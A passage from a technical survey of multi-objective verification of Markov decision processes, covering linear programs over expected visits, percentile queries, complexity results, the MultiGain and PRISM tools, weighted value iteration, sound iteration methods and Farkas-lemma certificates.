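Σ_{(s,a) in C} r_i(s, a) · x_N(s, a) ≥ c_i · Σ_{(s,a) in C} x_N(s, a).

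The sum on the right is the probability that a run belongs to the class and settles in C. Dividing by it would give the average reward of these runs but make the constraint nonlinear. The program checks a satisfaction bound by adding up the probabilities of all classes that meet the threshold, and an expectation bound by adding up the rewards of all classes.

In the paper's worked example, the expected averages of two rewards must be at least 1.1 and 0.5, and each reward's average must also reach 0.5 on a run with probability at least 0.8. One MEC has a single loop that pays 4 of the first reward per step. The other has two connected loops, like our P1 and P2, of which one pays 1 of the first reward and the other pays 1 of the second. The solution uses three kinds of runs:

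| Probability | Behaviour after settling | First average | Second average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | half the time in each connected loop | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | always the loop that pays 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | always the loop that pays the second reward | 0 | 1 |

The expected averages are 0.6 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 4 = 1.1 and 0.6 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 1 = 0.5. Each threshold holds with probability 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. At least 60% of runs must meet both thresholds, because two events of probability 0.8 both occur with probability at least 0.6. The scheduler needs infinite memory on these runs, for the same reason as in the two connected states.

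Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that such a run could move between the loops with probability 1/2^k in the kth step. Taken literally, this gives an expected total of at most 1 move, so every run would eventually stay in one loop. The construction in their proof avoids this by using longer and longer phases.

The number of classes doubles with each additional reward, so the program is polynomial in the size of the MDP but exponential in the number of rewards. If the query has only one joint satisfaction bound, two classes are enough, one for runs that meet all thresholds and one for the rest. The problem then takes polynomial time, even with expectation bounds.

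Deciding whether one scheduler can meet both joint and separate satisfaction bounds is NP-hard. The proof uses a ring of p states, one for each variable of a logical formula, with the actions "true" and "false" in each. Separate bounds require each of the 2p actions to have frequency 1/p with probability at least 1/2. A run visits each state once every p steps, so only one of the state's two actions can have frequency 1/p. In almost every run, each state must therefore have one action that is taken on all but a vanishing share of visits, which gives its variable a single value. A joint bound then requires these values to satisfy every part of the formula with probability at least 1/2.

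### MultiGain and its successor

MultiGain, presented in a 2015 paper, extends the probabilistic model checker PRISM to MDPs with several long-run averages. Its developers describe it as the first tool for such problems. Given bounds on the expected averages, it decides whether some scheduler meets them all and, if so, constructs one. It can also maximise one average subject to bounds on the others, or approximate the Pareto curve for two averages.

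One test model was a randomised protocol for the dining philosophers, who must share forks to eat. With three philosophers, the model has 956 states. MultiGain took 0.23 seconds to find that if at least 0.3 philosophers are eating on average, at most about 2.119 can be thinking on average. With five philosophers and 93,068 states, a similar query took about ten minutes. For a mutual-exclusion protocol with 668,836 states, the tool failed to find the best average within two hours. Brázdil and colleagues say the linear-programming solver is the main limit.

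Requiring a memoryless scheduler makes the problem harder, because each state must then belong to either the passing phase or the settled phase. MultiGain encodes this choice with binary variables. For three philosophers, MultiGain took 210 seconds to confirm that a memoryless scheduler can keep an average of 2.11 of them thinking, and 21 seconds to rule out 2.12.

*MULTIGAIN 2.0* (Bals, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2023) adds constraints on the long-run share of time spent in chosen states and on the probability of satisfying a temporal logic property, such as "no fire before the watering can". It also approximates Pareto curves for any number of averages.

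In their example, an agent moves on a 3 × 3 grid and earns 1 for each step on either of two burning cells. It must fetch a watering can before it visits a fire, and spend at least 25% of its time at home. The tool reports a best average reward of 0.5, but under its scheduler each run eventually settles into one of two disconnected cycles, one at the fires and one around home. The agent cannot stand still, so in the home cycle it is at home every second step. Half the runs must therefore settle there to reach 25%, and the other half never return home. This counts as a solution because the 25% requirement applies to the expected share of time across all runs, although Bals and colleagues call such results unintuitive.

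The tool can also limit the scheduler's memory. A scheduler that must spend 100% of its time in one state and still visit another infinitely often has to make the visits ever rarer, which takes unlimited memory. The user can instead specify the longest acceptable average gap between visits, and the tool computes the smallest amount by which it must relax the other bounds. With an average gap of 1,000 steps, for instance, the scheduler spends at least 0.1% of its time away from the first state. The resulting scheduler needs only two memory values.

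On grids of 128 × 128 cells, average running times ranged from 2.5 to 26 seconds for queries without a reward to maximise, and from 107 to 883 seconds for queries with one. Bals and colleagues acknowledge that Storm uses value iteration to handle several long-run averages more efficiently, but they know of no other tool that combines such averages with both added kinds of constraints.

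## Many targets on one run: where the method becomes exponential

Another robot starts in a corridor and must visit k rooms in any order, each with its own probability bound. Every trip to a room succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot stranded. After a successful trip the robot returns to the corridor, so the rooms are not absorbing and one run can visit several of them.

Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, with a bound of 0.7 for each. A memoryless scheduler picks A with the same probability q every time, so it visits A with probability 0.8q/(0.8q + 0.2). With q = 0.5 this is 2/3 for both rooms, and any other q lowers one of the two probabilities. No memoryless scheduler meets both bounds, because it risks trips to rooms the robot has already visited.

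### Recording the visited rooms

The remedy is to make the set of visited rooms part of the state. The new system, called a product, contains one copy of the model for each possible set, and a successful trip to a new room moves the robot to another copy:

| Visited so far | After a successful trip to A | After a successful trip to B |
|---|---|---|
| none | {A} | {B} |
| {A} | {A} | {A, B} |
| {B} | {A, B} | {B} |
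| {A, B} | {A, B} | {A, B} |

Every state also gets a "finish" action, which leads to an absorbing state that records the current set. The target for room A consists of the absorbing states whose set contains A. Finishing early is harmless when all bounds are lower bounds, since further trips could only add rooms. All targets are now absorbing, so the linear program of expected visits applies.

Let a be the probability that the first trip goes to A, and let the second trip always go to the other room. The robot then visits A with probability 0.8a + 0.64(1 − a) and B with probability 0.64a + 0.8(1 − a). Both probabilities are at least 0.7 if a lies between 0.375 and 0.625. The scheduler is memoryless on the product, and in the original model it needs memory only for the visited set.

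With three rooms there are eight copies, one for each subset of the rooms. The robot can visit each room with probability 0.65 by choosing the order at random. It can't reach 0.66 for each, because the three probabilities would then add up to 1.98. Their sum is the expected number of different rooms visited, which is at most 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.952.

Each additional room doubles the number of copies. The last column leaves out the "finish" states and impossible combinations, such as being in room A without having visited it.

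| Rooms | States in the model | Copies | Reachable states in the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 28 |
| 10 | 12 | 1,024 | 7,168 |
| 20 | 22 | 1,048,576 | 12,582,912 |

Etessami and colleagues use the same plan for general temporal properties. Automata track each property, and the product gets one absorbing state for each set of properties. A scheduler may move to a set's absorbing state from any state where it could go on to satisfy every property in the set with probability 1.

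For a fixed number k of constraints, the running time is still polynomial in the size of the MDP, because 2^k is a constant. If solving the linear program took cubic time, three rooms would multiply the running time by up to 8³ = 512, whatever the size of the model.

### Targets that need fewer copies

The product can be much smaller if the target sets are nested, meaning each contains the one before. Suppose a player collects prizes and must meet one probability requirement for winning a prize worth at least 3 and another for winning a prize worth at least 5. A prize worth 5 counts for both, so it is enough to record the best prize so far. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, show that k nested targets need only k + 1 copies, which makes the problem polynomial in the number of targets too.

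Some memory is still necessary. In their example, a single state offers several gambles. When there are three, gamble i succeeds with probability i/(i + 1) and otherwise ends the run. Success in gamble 3 counts for one target, success in gamble 2 for two, and success in gamble 1 for all three. After succeeding in gamble 3 or 2, the player may continue.

If the bounds are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the only scheduler that meets them tries gamble 3, then 2, then 1. Any other first choice succeeds with probability below 3/4, which breaks the first bound. The same reasoning determines the second and third choices, so the scheduler must distinguish three visits to the same state.

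### Why a general shortcut is unlikely

Randour and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for arbitrary target sets, even if every bound is 1. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, so a polynomial-time method for this problem would imply P = NP.

The proof translates logical formulas into MDPs. For example, the formula "for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)" becomes an MDP in which a coin toss sets x to true or false and the scheduler then sets y. Each bracketed clause becomes a target set containing the states that make the clause true. The first target is {x true, y true} and the second is {x false, y false}. The scheduler visits both targets with probability 1 by always setting y to the opposite of x.

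If the scheduler had to choose y before the toss, it would miss one of the targets half the time. Correspondingly, the formula "there is a y such that for every x …" is false. Longer formulas translate into alternating choices and coin tosses in the same way. A bound of 1 means that the scheduler must succeed for every outcome of the tosses, as "for every" requires. Randomising doesn't help, because every choice the scheduler might make would have to succeed.

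The same pair of clauses shows how much memory a scheduler may need. Suppose ten coin tosses are followed by ten choices, and each choice must be the opposite of the corresponding toss. This takes 20 targets. If the scheduler had fewer than 2^10 = 1,024 memory values, it would end up with the same value after two different sequences of tosses. It would then treat both alike, although they require opposite choices for at least one toss.

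A recursive procedure shows that the problem is in PSPACE. For each target state, it checks whether a scheduler starting there can visit the remaining targets with probability 1. It then checks whether a scheduler can, with probability 1, reach a target state that passed this check before entering any that failed. The recursion is never deeper than the number of targets, so the procedure needs little memory, though it may take exponential time. For bounds below 1, the known algorithms also take exponential time, and Delgrange and colleagues knew of no proof that polynomial memory is enough.

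### Percentile queries

Visiting a target is the simplest case of what Randour and colleagues call a percentile query. Each constraint in such a query requires some quantity to reach a threshold on a run with at least a given probability. For example, a journey might have to take less than one time limit in half of all cases and less than a longer limit in 95% of them. The difficulty depends on the quantity:

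| Quantity measured on a run | Several constraints on different quantities |
|---|---|
| Largest reward seen | polynomial in the model, exponential in the query; PSPACE-hard |
| Largest reward seen infinitely often | polynomial |
| Long-run average, limit superior | polynomial |
| Long-run average, limit inferior | polynomial in the model, exponential in the query |
| Total until a target, no negative rewards | polynomial in the model, exponential in the query; PSPACE-hard |
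| Total until a target, rewards of both signs | undecidable |
| Discounted total | not known to be decidable |

The two kinds of long-run average differ because of conflicts inside end components. The limit superior is the highest value that a run's average keeps coming back to. In the earlier run, which alternates between two connected states and makes each stay ten times as long as the last, the limit superior of the share of time spent in each state is about 0.91, so the run meets a threshold of 0.9 for both. The limit inferiors of the two shares cannot both exceed one half.

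More generally, with the limit superior, a scheduler can achieve the best value of every average at once within the same end component. The verifier then only has to decide which MEC the scheduler should settle in, which is a reachability problem with absorbing targets. With the limit inferior, the verifier again has to sort runs into classes by the thresholds they meet, which makes the method exponential in the size of the query.

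Totals are also hard because the verifier has to record the running total. For a time limit, this takes a copy of the model for every possible value of the time used so far. A limit of 1,000,000 has seven digits but may need a million copies. Deciding even a single constraint of this kind is PSPACE-hard. For discounted totals, Randour and colleagues give an algorithm that is correct unless the thresholds fall in a zone of uncertainty, which the user can make as narrow as desired.

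### Conflicts inside one end component

Requirements on a run's long-term behavior can be hard to combine even before building a linear program. A Rabin condition is a list of pairs (F, E) of state sets, and a run satisfies it if, for at least one pair, it visits F infinitely often and eventually stays in E. A scheduler can therefore satisfy the condition within an end component if, for some pair, the component contains a state of F and lies entirely within E.

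Checking a single condition is easy. For each pair, the algorithm removes the states outside E, computes the MECs of what is left, and looks for a MEC that contains a state of F. With several conditions, a pair from each must hold in the same end component, so ten conditions with three pairs each give 3^10 = 59,049 combinations to try.

Baier and colleagues proved this problem NP-complete with their hub-and-spoke MDP, in which each spoke stands for a logical variable. The clause "x or not y" becomes a Rabin condition with two pairs. The pair ({x}, S), where S is the set of all states, requires the component to contain spoke x, and the pair (S, S without y) requires it to leave out spoke y. A component that satisfies all the conditions then corresponds to truth values that satisfy all the clauses.

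The difficulty comes from requirements to leave states out. If every condition only required certain states to appear infinitely often, a whole MEC would always be at least as good as any part of it.

Hardness results that rest on P ≠ NP still stand. But any finer lower bound for MDPs that relied on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis lost that support in October 2026, when OpenAI refuted the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow noted on the blog *Computational Complexity*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. The practical effect is small for now. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory.

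### A Pareto curve with too many corners

Even with two absorbing targets, computing the whole Pareto curve, instead of an answer for one pair of bounds, can take more than polynomial time. Etessami and colleagues construct MDPs with n states whose curve has n^Ω(log n) corners, meaning at least n^(c·log n) for some constant c > 0. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, so no algorithm can list them all in polynomial time, whether or not P equals NP.

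The proof starts from a known family of graphs in which every edge has two costs, such as time and money. The nodes lie in layers, and each path from start to finish uses one edge per layer. The trade-off curve between the two total costs already has this many corners. Etessami and colleagues turn each edge into an action that moves to the next node with probability 1/2, ends in a red or a blue target with small probabilities, and otherwise stops without reaching either target.

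The scheduler gets to layer i with probability 1/2^i, whichever path it follows. To cancel this factor, an edge with first cost c leads to red with probability

2^i · (2h − c) / (8h · 2^n),

where h is the largest cost and n here is the number of edges on a path. Suppose h = 4 and a path has two edges with first costs 3 and 1. The first edge contributes 5/128 to the probability of red and the second contributes 1/2 · 14/128 = 7/128, which makes 12/128. Each extra unit of cost lowers the total by 1/128, wherever on the path it occurs. The probability of blue depends on the second cost in the same way. Cheaper paths therefore give higher probabilities, and the corners of the two curves correspond.

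A designer can avoid the problem by accepting a small error. An ε-approximate Pareto curve is a set of achievable vectors that contains, for every achievable vector r, some t with r ≤ (1 + ε)t in every entry. In the example with three actions and two targets, the corner (0.5, 0.5) alone is such a set for ε = 0.6, since 1.6 times 0.5 is 0.8, which covers both 0.6 and 0.8.

Few vectors are enough because one can divide the range of the first probability into steps, each ending at 1 + ε times its starting value, and keep the best second probability for each step. With ε = 0.01, about 700 steps cover the range from 0.001 to 1, however many corners the exact curve has. Etessami and colleagues use a general result by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis on linear programs with several objectives to show that one can compute an approximate curve in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and 1/ε. For two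 targets, Diakonikolas and Yannakakis later showed how to find, in polynomial time, an approximate curve with the fewest points.

### Schedulers that may not randomise

Approximation by weighted sums requires the achievable set to be convex, which randomisation guarantees. Without randomisation, the achievable set in the three-action example contains only the three deterministic vectors and all points below and to the left of each. This set is shaped like a staircase and no longer contains (0.55, 0.25).

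Among deterministic schedulers, maximizing a weighted sum of the probabilities can miss one that meets every bound. Suppose the only deterministic schedulers reach two targets with probabilities (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). Only the third reaches each target with probability at least 0.3, but no choice of weights selects it, because one of the other two always has a higher weighted sum.

Delgrange and colleagues prove hardness by adapting the subset-sum argument for discounted rewards. A random first step now leads to the state for 3, 5 or 8 with probability 3/16, 5/16 or 8/16, and each of the two actions there leads to a different absorbing target instead of earning a reward. The bounds become 7/16 and 9/16. Memory would not help, because each state has only one possible history.

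Their algorithm uses a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each state s and action α, a variable a(s, α) is 1 if the scheduler takes α in s and 0 otherwise. For each target, further variables x hold lower estimates of the probability of reaching it. They are fixed at 1 in the target and at 0 in states that can't reach it. For lower bounds on reachability, the main constraints at other states are

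- Σ_α a(s, α) = 1
- x(s, α) ≤ Σ_t P(s, α, t) · x(t)
- x(s, α) ≤ a(s, α)
- x(s) ≤ Σ_α x(s, α)

The third constraint sets the estimate to 0 for every action the scheduler does not take. The last constraint then bounds x(s) by the estimate for the chosen action, and the query's bound applies to x at the initial state.

End components again cause a problem, because the constraints still allow the value 1 at both junction and depot if the drone always retreats and returns. The program therefore marks states from which the chosen actions never lead out of an end component, and sets their values to 0. If it marks a state, it must also mark every possible next state. To ensure that these loops are marked, the program sends some flow into every state of the component and requires all of it to drain through an exit or at a marked state. In a loop that the scheduler never leaves, the flow can only drain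 at a marked state.

A second version of the program uses expected visits, which can be positive only for chosen actions. It applies when every objective is a total reward. It has fewer variables and was faster on almost every benchmark.

To approximate the Pareto curve, the tool solves such a program for one direction at a time. Each solution shows that some region is achievable and may rule out another, and the search continues in the regions still undecided. Delgrange and colleagues implemented this in Storm and tested it on 13 benchmarks with a two-hour time limit. With a precision of 1% of each objective's range, it finished 12 of 13 smaller instances and 10 of 12 larger ones. At 0.1%, it finished 10 of the smaller instances and 2 of the larger ones.

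The number of states was a poor predictor of running time. A drone-planning model with about 400,000 states took 59 minutes at the coarser precision, while a job-scheduling model with only 117 states took 34 minutes. Adding an objective could also greatly increase the running time. For a team-formation model with 1,847 states, going from two objectives to three raised the time from 2 to 165 seconds, and for a version with about 10,000 states it raised the time from 18 seconds to more than two hours.

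Memory can partly replace randomisation. Suppose one action reaches the first target with probability 1, while another reaches the second target with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to the same state. A deterministic scheduler can reach the targets with probabilities 1/8 and 7/8 by taking the second action up to three times and then the first. A memoryless randomised scheduler can achieve the same probabilities by taking the first action with probability 1/15 on each visit. For probabilities 1/2^k and 1 − 1/2^k, the deterministic scheduler has to count to k, so the memory it needs depends on the bounds as well as on the number of targets.

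Delgrange and colleagues therefore let the user set the number K of memory values. They build a product with K copies of the model, in which each action also selects the next memory value, and search it for a deterministic memoryless scheduler. On a polling system benchmark, deterministic schedulers that could switch once between two memory values did better than those that recorded which targets they had visited, although recording the visited targets would be optimal if the scheduler could randomise.

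## Network protocols checked by weighted value iteration

If schedulers may randomise, the achievable set is convex, and weighted sums no longer miss any achievable vector. In 2012 Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, used this to answer joint queries without solving a linear program as large as the model. Their algorithm keeps a list of vectors that some scheduler achieves. Call the set of all mixtures of these vectors, and everything below such a mixture, the known region. For a requested vector r, the algorithm works as follows:

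1. Choose weights, none of them negative, that separate r from the known region. This means that r has a higher weighted sum than any vector in the region. At the start the region is empty, so any weights will do.
2. Find a scheduler that maximises the weighted sum of the probabilities, and compute its vector q.
3. If the weighted sum of q is lower than that of r, answer no.
4. Otherwise add q to the list. If r now lies in the known region, answer yes. If not, return to step 1.

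Step 2 is an ordinary single-objective problem, because the weights act as rewards for reaching the targets. Step 3 is correct because no scheduler has a higher weighted sum than q. If the answer is "yes", the algorithm also returns a scheduler that picks one of the schedulers from step 2 at random before the first move and follows it throughout.

### Two traces

In the example with three actions and two targets, a1 gives the vector (0.6, 0), a2 gives (0, 0.8) and a3 gives (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the request is (0.55, 0.25) and the search starts with equal weights. Action a3 has the highest weighted sum, so the first vector is (0.5, 0.5). This falls short on P1 only, so the weights (1, 0) separate the request from the known region. Action a1 is best under these weights and adds the vector (0.6, 0). The request is the midpoint of the two vectors, so a scheduler that chooses a1 and a3 with probability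 1/2 each meets it.

The request (0.4, 0.6) takes three rounds:

| Weights | Sum for a1 | Sum for a2 | Sum for a3 | Sum for the request | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | (0, 0.8) |
| (3, 5) | 1.8 | 4 | 4 | 4.2 | none |

After the second round, the best known mixture with 0.4 for P1 has only 0.56 for P2. The line through (0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5) consists of the points with 3x + 5y = 4, which gives the weights for the third round. No scheduler can exceed 4, but the request needs 4.2, so the answer is no. (These final weights can also serve as a proof of the answer.)

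Many weights may separate the request from the region, and the choice affects the number of rounds. Forejt and colleagues recommend starting with each objective alone and then choosing the weights with the widest margin between the request and the vectors found so far. A tiny linear program finds these weights, with one variable for each objective, one for the margin and one inequality for each vector. For (0.4, 0.6), this rule gives (1, 0), (0, 1), (4, 3) and finally (3, 5), which is one round more than in the trace above.

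The search always ends, because each round that doesn't settle the query finds a vector on a new face of the Pareto curve. The curve can have very many corners, but answering one query usually requires only a few of them.

With small changes, the same search can maximise one probability subject to bounds on the others. To maximise the probability of reaching P1 while reaching P2 with probability at least 0.25, the search starts from a request of (0, 0.25) and raises the first entry whenever the known region allows it. In the example, this entry rises to 0.4125 once the search finds a1 and a2, and to 0.55 once it finds a3. A check with the weights (5, 1) then shows that no scheduler can do better.

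To draw the whole curve, the algorithm bounds it from below with the vectors and from above with the weights, since each set of weights rules out everything above a line. It then picks new weights where the two bounds are furthest apart, and stops when the gap is small enough. In the example, the five sets of weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (4, 3), (5, 1) and (3, 5) give the exact curve.

### Value iteration inside each round

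Almost all the computing time goes into step 2, for which Forejt and colleagues use value iteration. Suppose again that a failed a1 leads back to s, and let the weights be (2, 1). If x is the current estimate for s, the next estimate is the largest of

- 1.2 + 0.4x for a1,
- 0.8 for a2,
- 1.5 for a3.

The estimates start at 0 and rise through 1.5, 1.8, 1.92 and 1.968 towards 2. In the first update a3 gives the highest value, but from the second update on a1 does, because it allows another attempt. A second phase keeps the chosen actions fixed and computes each probability separately. For a1, the estimates for P1 rise through 0.6, 0.84 and 0.936 towards 1, while P2 stays at 0, so the new vector is (1, 0).

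A third phase handles deadlines by working backwards from them. If both targets count only when the scheduler reaches them within two steps, a3 is best with one step left and a1 is best with two, so the scheduler tries a1 first and switches to a3 if a1 fails. This gives the vector (0.8, 0.2). A linear program would need a separate copy of the model for each step up to the deadline.

Loops require some care even here, because the published pseudocode does not specify how to break ties, such as the drone's tie between flying direct and retreating. If a program chose retreating, the second phase would compute a delivery probability of 0, and step 3 could then reject an achievable request. A program can avoid this by changing its chosen action only when another is strictly better.

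### The 2012 experiments

Forejt and colleagues added the method to PRISM and compared it with their 2011 linear-programming implementation. They ran both on a PC with 8 GB of memory. Some queries came from component-by-component verification of two protocols: a randomised consensus protocol, in which processes must agree on a value, and Zeroconf, which devices use to choose their own network addresses. Others came from existing PRISM models of team formation, task scheduling and power management. The times below are for maximising or minimising one objective subject to a bound on another.

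| Model | States | Linear programming | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf | 17,221 | 19.6 s | 0.76 s |
| Consensus, 3 processes | 61,017 | 144 s | 0.87 s |
| Consensus, 3 processes | 181,129 | out of memory | 2.83 s |
| Team formation | 907,993 | out of memory | 5.66 s |
| Task scheduling | 31,965 | 59 s | 6.1 s |
| Task scheduling | 2,457,510 | out of memory | 3,939 s |

The weighted search was faster than linear programming on every model that both could solve. The smallest speedup was about threefold, on a variant of Zeroconf. The largest model that linear programming could handle had 96,665 states, and the largest model in the table had about 25 times as many.

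These queries were fast partly because each needed only two to eight rounds. Computing a whole Pareto curve took at most 11 rounds with two objectives, but about 60 for the team-formation model with three. For the largest version of that model, adding the third objective raised the time for the curve from 13 to 142 seconds. The power-management model had only 636 states, but its objectives had deadlines of 100 to 300 steps, which the linear-programming implementation did not support. The weighted search answered these queries in under five seconds.

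### Present tools and their speed

PRISM still offers both value iteration and linear programming. According to the manual page *Multi-objective Properties*, value iteration is the default, and linear programming supports neither deadlines nor Pareto curves. Storm, whose version 1.13.0 appeared in May 2026, also includes multi-objective analysis. In 2025 Baier and colleagues noted that PRISM, unlike Storm, could handle several general temporal properties at once.

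For models too large for either approach, *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) estimates the trade-offs by sampling schedulers and simulating runs under each. This can show that a vector is achievable, up to statistical error, but it cannot rule one out, because the sample may miss better schedulers.

*The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, March 2026) is the most recent broad comparison of algorithms. It covers single-objective queries, the kind that each round of the weighted search has to solve. The team ran 80 benchmarks of moderate difficulty in Storm and mcsta, with a limit of 15 minutes each, and counted a result as wrong if its relative error exceeded 0.001.

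Ordinary value iteration in Storm solved 74 of the 80 correctly, gave 5 wrong results and failed to finish one. Gurobi, the best of ten linear-programming solvers, solved 47 correctly and got one wrong. HiGHS, the fastest open-source solver, solved 38. Preprocessing helped the solvers considerably. Linear programming is the only one of the three methods known to take polynomial time, but even with preprocessing it almost always did worse than the alternatives.

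The third method, policy iteration, starts with any deterministic memoryless scheduler and computes its value in every state by solving a system of linear equations. It then switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats both steps until no switch helps. It works best when the first scheduler comes from a few rounds of value iteration.

No method is best on every model. On 200 models from a runtime-monitoring application, value iteration was clearly worse than the other two and often gave wrong results. Hartmanns and colleagues still consider a version of value iteration that bounds its error a sensible default, but they advise trying several configurations on difficult models.

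Linear programming also solves only one problem per joint query, while the weighted search solves a new one in every round. The 2026 comparison does not measure the effect of this difference, but it should be small when a query needs only a few rounds.

### Stopping too early

Ordinary value iteration can give wrong results, mostly because of its stopping rule. It stops when an update changes the estimates by less than some threshold, such as 0.000001, even if they are still far from the true values. Suppose a station sends a message over a very poor link. Each attempt delivers the message with probability 0.0000005 and destroys it with the same probability; otherwise, the station tries again. Delivery and loss are equally likely, so the true delivery probability is 0.5. But the first update raises the estimate from 0 to only 0.0000005, a change smaller than the threshold, so the computation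 stops there.

Large probabilities can cause the same problem. Hartmanns and colleagues construct a model with two chains of n states, one leading to a goal and the other to a failure state. In each state the scheduler can jump, which ends the run and succeeds with probability 1/2, or try to walk one step along the chain, which half the time sends it back to the start instead. The best scheduler succeeds with probability 2/3 by walking in every state except the last one before failure, where it jumps. With n = 20, when the advantage of walking first affects the value computed for the start state, it raises that value by about 0.0000005. Ordinary value iteration in both tools stopped too early and reported 0.5.

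Linear programming and policy iteration are exact in theory, but their implementations also give wrong results on this model because they round numbers and tolerate small errors. With default settings, Gurobi was correct only up to n = 18 and Storm's policy iteration up to n = 20. Tightening Gurobi's tolerance from 10^−6 to 10^−9 made it correct up to n = 28. Storm's exact arithmetic gave correct results but took longer.

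Policy iteration can magnify a small error. In another of their examples, one action succeeds with probability 0.1. The other succeeds with probability δ/2, fails with probability δ/2, and otherwise returns to the same choice, so choosing it every time succeeds with probability 0.5. If policy iteration starts with the first action, it judges the second by the gain from using it once and then returning to the first, which is only 0.4δ. When δ is 0.000002, that gain is 0.0000008, and an equation solver with an error of 0.000001 can hide it. Policy iteration then stops at 0.1 instead of reaching 0.5, although every value it computed was accurate to within 0.000001.

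In the weighted search, stopping value iteration too early mainly risks a wrong "no". If every bound is a lower bound, value iteration approaches each probability from below, so the vectors it finds are achievable, apart from rounding errors. But rejecting a request requires an upper bound on the best weighted sum, which an estimate from below doesn't provide. When the request sets upper bounds on rewards, a "yes" may be wrong instead, because the search maximises negative rewards, which value iteration approaches from above.

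### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration computes a second sequence of estimates that starts from 1 and approaches the value from above. The true value lies between the two sequences, and the method stops when they are close enough. For the poor link, both sequences approach 0.5 but take nearly 14 million updates to come within 0.000001 of each other.

The upper sequence can get stuck at 1 in an end component, as it did in the robot's two rooms, so programs merge the maximal end components first.

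*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) replaces the second sequence with a different quantity, the probability that the outcome is still undecided after k steps. To see why this helps, fix a scheduler. For each undecided state s, let x(s) be the probability of reaching the target from s within k steps, and y(s) the probability that the run is still undecided then. If u is the largest true value of any undecided state, the true value of s is at most x(s) + u · y(s). Applying this to the state whose value is u gives

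u ≤ x(s) / (1 − y(s)),

so the largest such quotient over all undecided states is an upper bound for all of them. The smallest quotient is a lower bound by the same argument.

For the poor link, one step gives x = 0.0000005 and 1 − y = 0.000001, so both bounds are exactly 0.5. Larger models need more steps, and if the scheduler is not fixed, the best action may depend on the value assumed for the undecided runs. End components again have to be merged first, because if the robot can keep moving between its rooms, y stays at 1 after any number of steps and the quotient is undefined.

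Optimistic value iteration starts like the ordinary method. When the estimates seem to have settled, it guesses slightly higher values and applies an update to them. If no value rises, the guess is a valid upper bound, because the true values are the smallest solution of the equations and so can't exceed it. If the check fails, the algorithm continues with a stricter threshold. For the poor link, an update raises any guess below 0.5, so the method cannot accept the false result that the ordinary one accepted.

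A guess that passes this check is valid even if the model has end components, but the algorithm may never find such a guess unless it merges those components. Hartmanns and colleagues found that optimistic value iteration did not terminate on several benchmarks with end components until the program merged them.

On the 80 benchmarks, none of the three sound methods gave a wrong result in Storm. In mcsta, optimistic value iteration gave 2 wrong results, interval iteration 12 and sound value iteration 13. The team attributes these errors at least partly to bugs in mcsta's code for merging end components. In Storm, interval iteration and optimistic value iteration each solved 77 of the 80 benchmarks, so a method can be sound and still solve nearly all the models.

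### Sound answers to joint queries

The weighted search is sound only if it keeps both lower and upper bounds in every round. It can answer yes if the request lies in the region built from lower bounds on each scheduler's probabilities, and no if an upper bound on the best weighted sum is below the weighted sum of the requested probabilities. Otherwise, it has to compute more precisely or try new weights.

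Tool developers have only recently examined such queries systematically. In *The State of Multi-Objective Model Checking*, van Wijk (2024) found several mistakes in leading model checkers, traced their origins and corrected most of them. He also reimplemented the most common published algorithms and found mistakes in some of the papers. Hartmanns, Quatmann and van Wijk (2026) followed up with *Tools and Algorithms for Sound Multi-Objective Probabilistic Model Checking*. The tools it presents approximate the answer from above and below and converge towards sound results, according to RWTH Aachen's *1-2-3 Papers at Formal Methods 2026*.

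Even sound approximations may never show whether a request exactly on the Pareto curve, such as (0.55, 0.25), can be met. If the lower approximation always stays slightly below the curve and the upper one slightly above it, the request remains between them at every precision. Baier and colleagues avoid this by running the weighted search with policy iteration in exact arithmetic, storing every probability as a fraction.

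## Checkable certificates for a yes and for a no

Exact arithmetic rules out rounding errors, but the program that uses it may still contain bugs. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists four sources of error in model checkers: programming mistakes, unsound algorithms whose flaws have gone unnoticed, rounding, and faults in outside software such as commercial linear-programming solvers.

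A certifying algorithm guards against all four by returning a certificate with its verdict. Anyone can then check the certificate with a much simpler program, regardless of how the model checker found it. A faulty model checker may fail to produce a valid certificate, but a correct certificate checker will never accept a certificate for a wrong verdict.

For joint queries, the certificates come from the linear program of expected visits. A solution of the program proves a yes, but proving a no requires showing that no solution exists, which is harder.

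### Farkas' lemma

Suppose two numbers a and b must satisfy a + b ≤ 1, a ≥ 0.6 and b ≥ 0.6. Adding the last two inequalities gives a + b ≥ 1.2, which contradicts the first, so no such numbers exist. Trying out pairs of numbers could not prove this.

Farkas' lemma, a basic result of linear algebra, states that if a finite list of linear inequalities has no solution, one can prove this by multiplying the inequalities by suitable non-negative numbers and adding them up to get a contradiction. Anyone who knows the multipliers can check the proof with a few multiplications and additions.

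In their 2024 paper, Baier and colleagues applied the lemma to the version of the program that lets flow disappear. Its targets F₁, …, F_k are absorbing and their bounds are r₁, …, r_k. Write P(s, a, F_i) for the probability that action a leads from s directly into F_i. The conditions are

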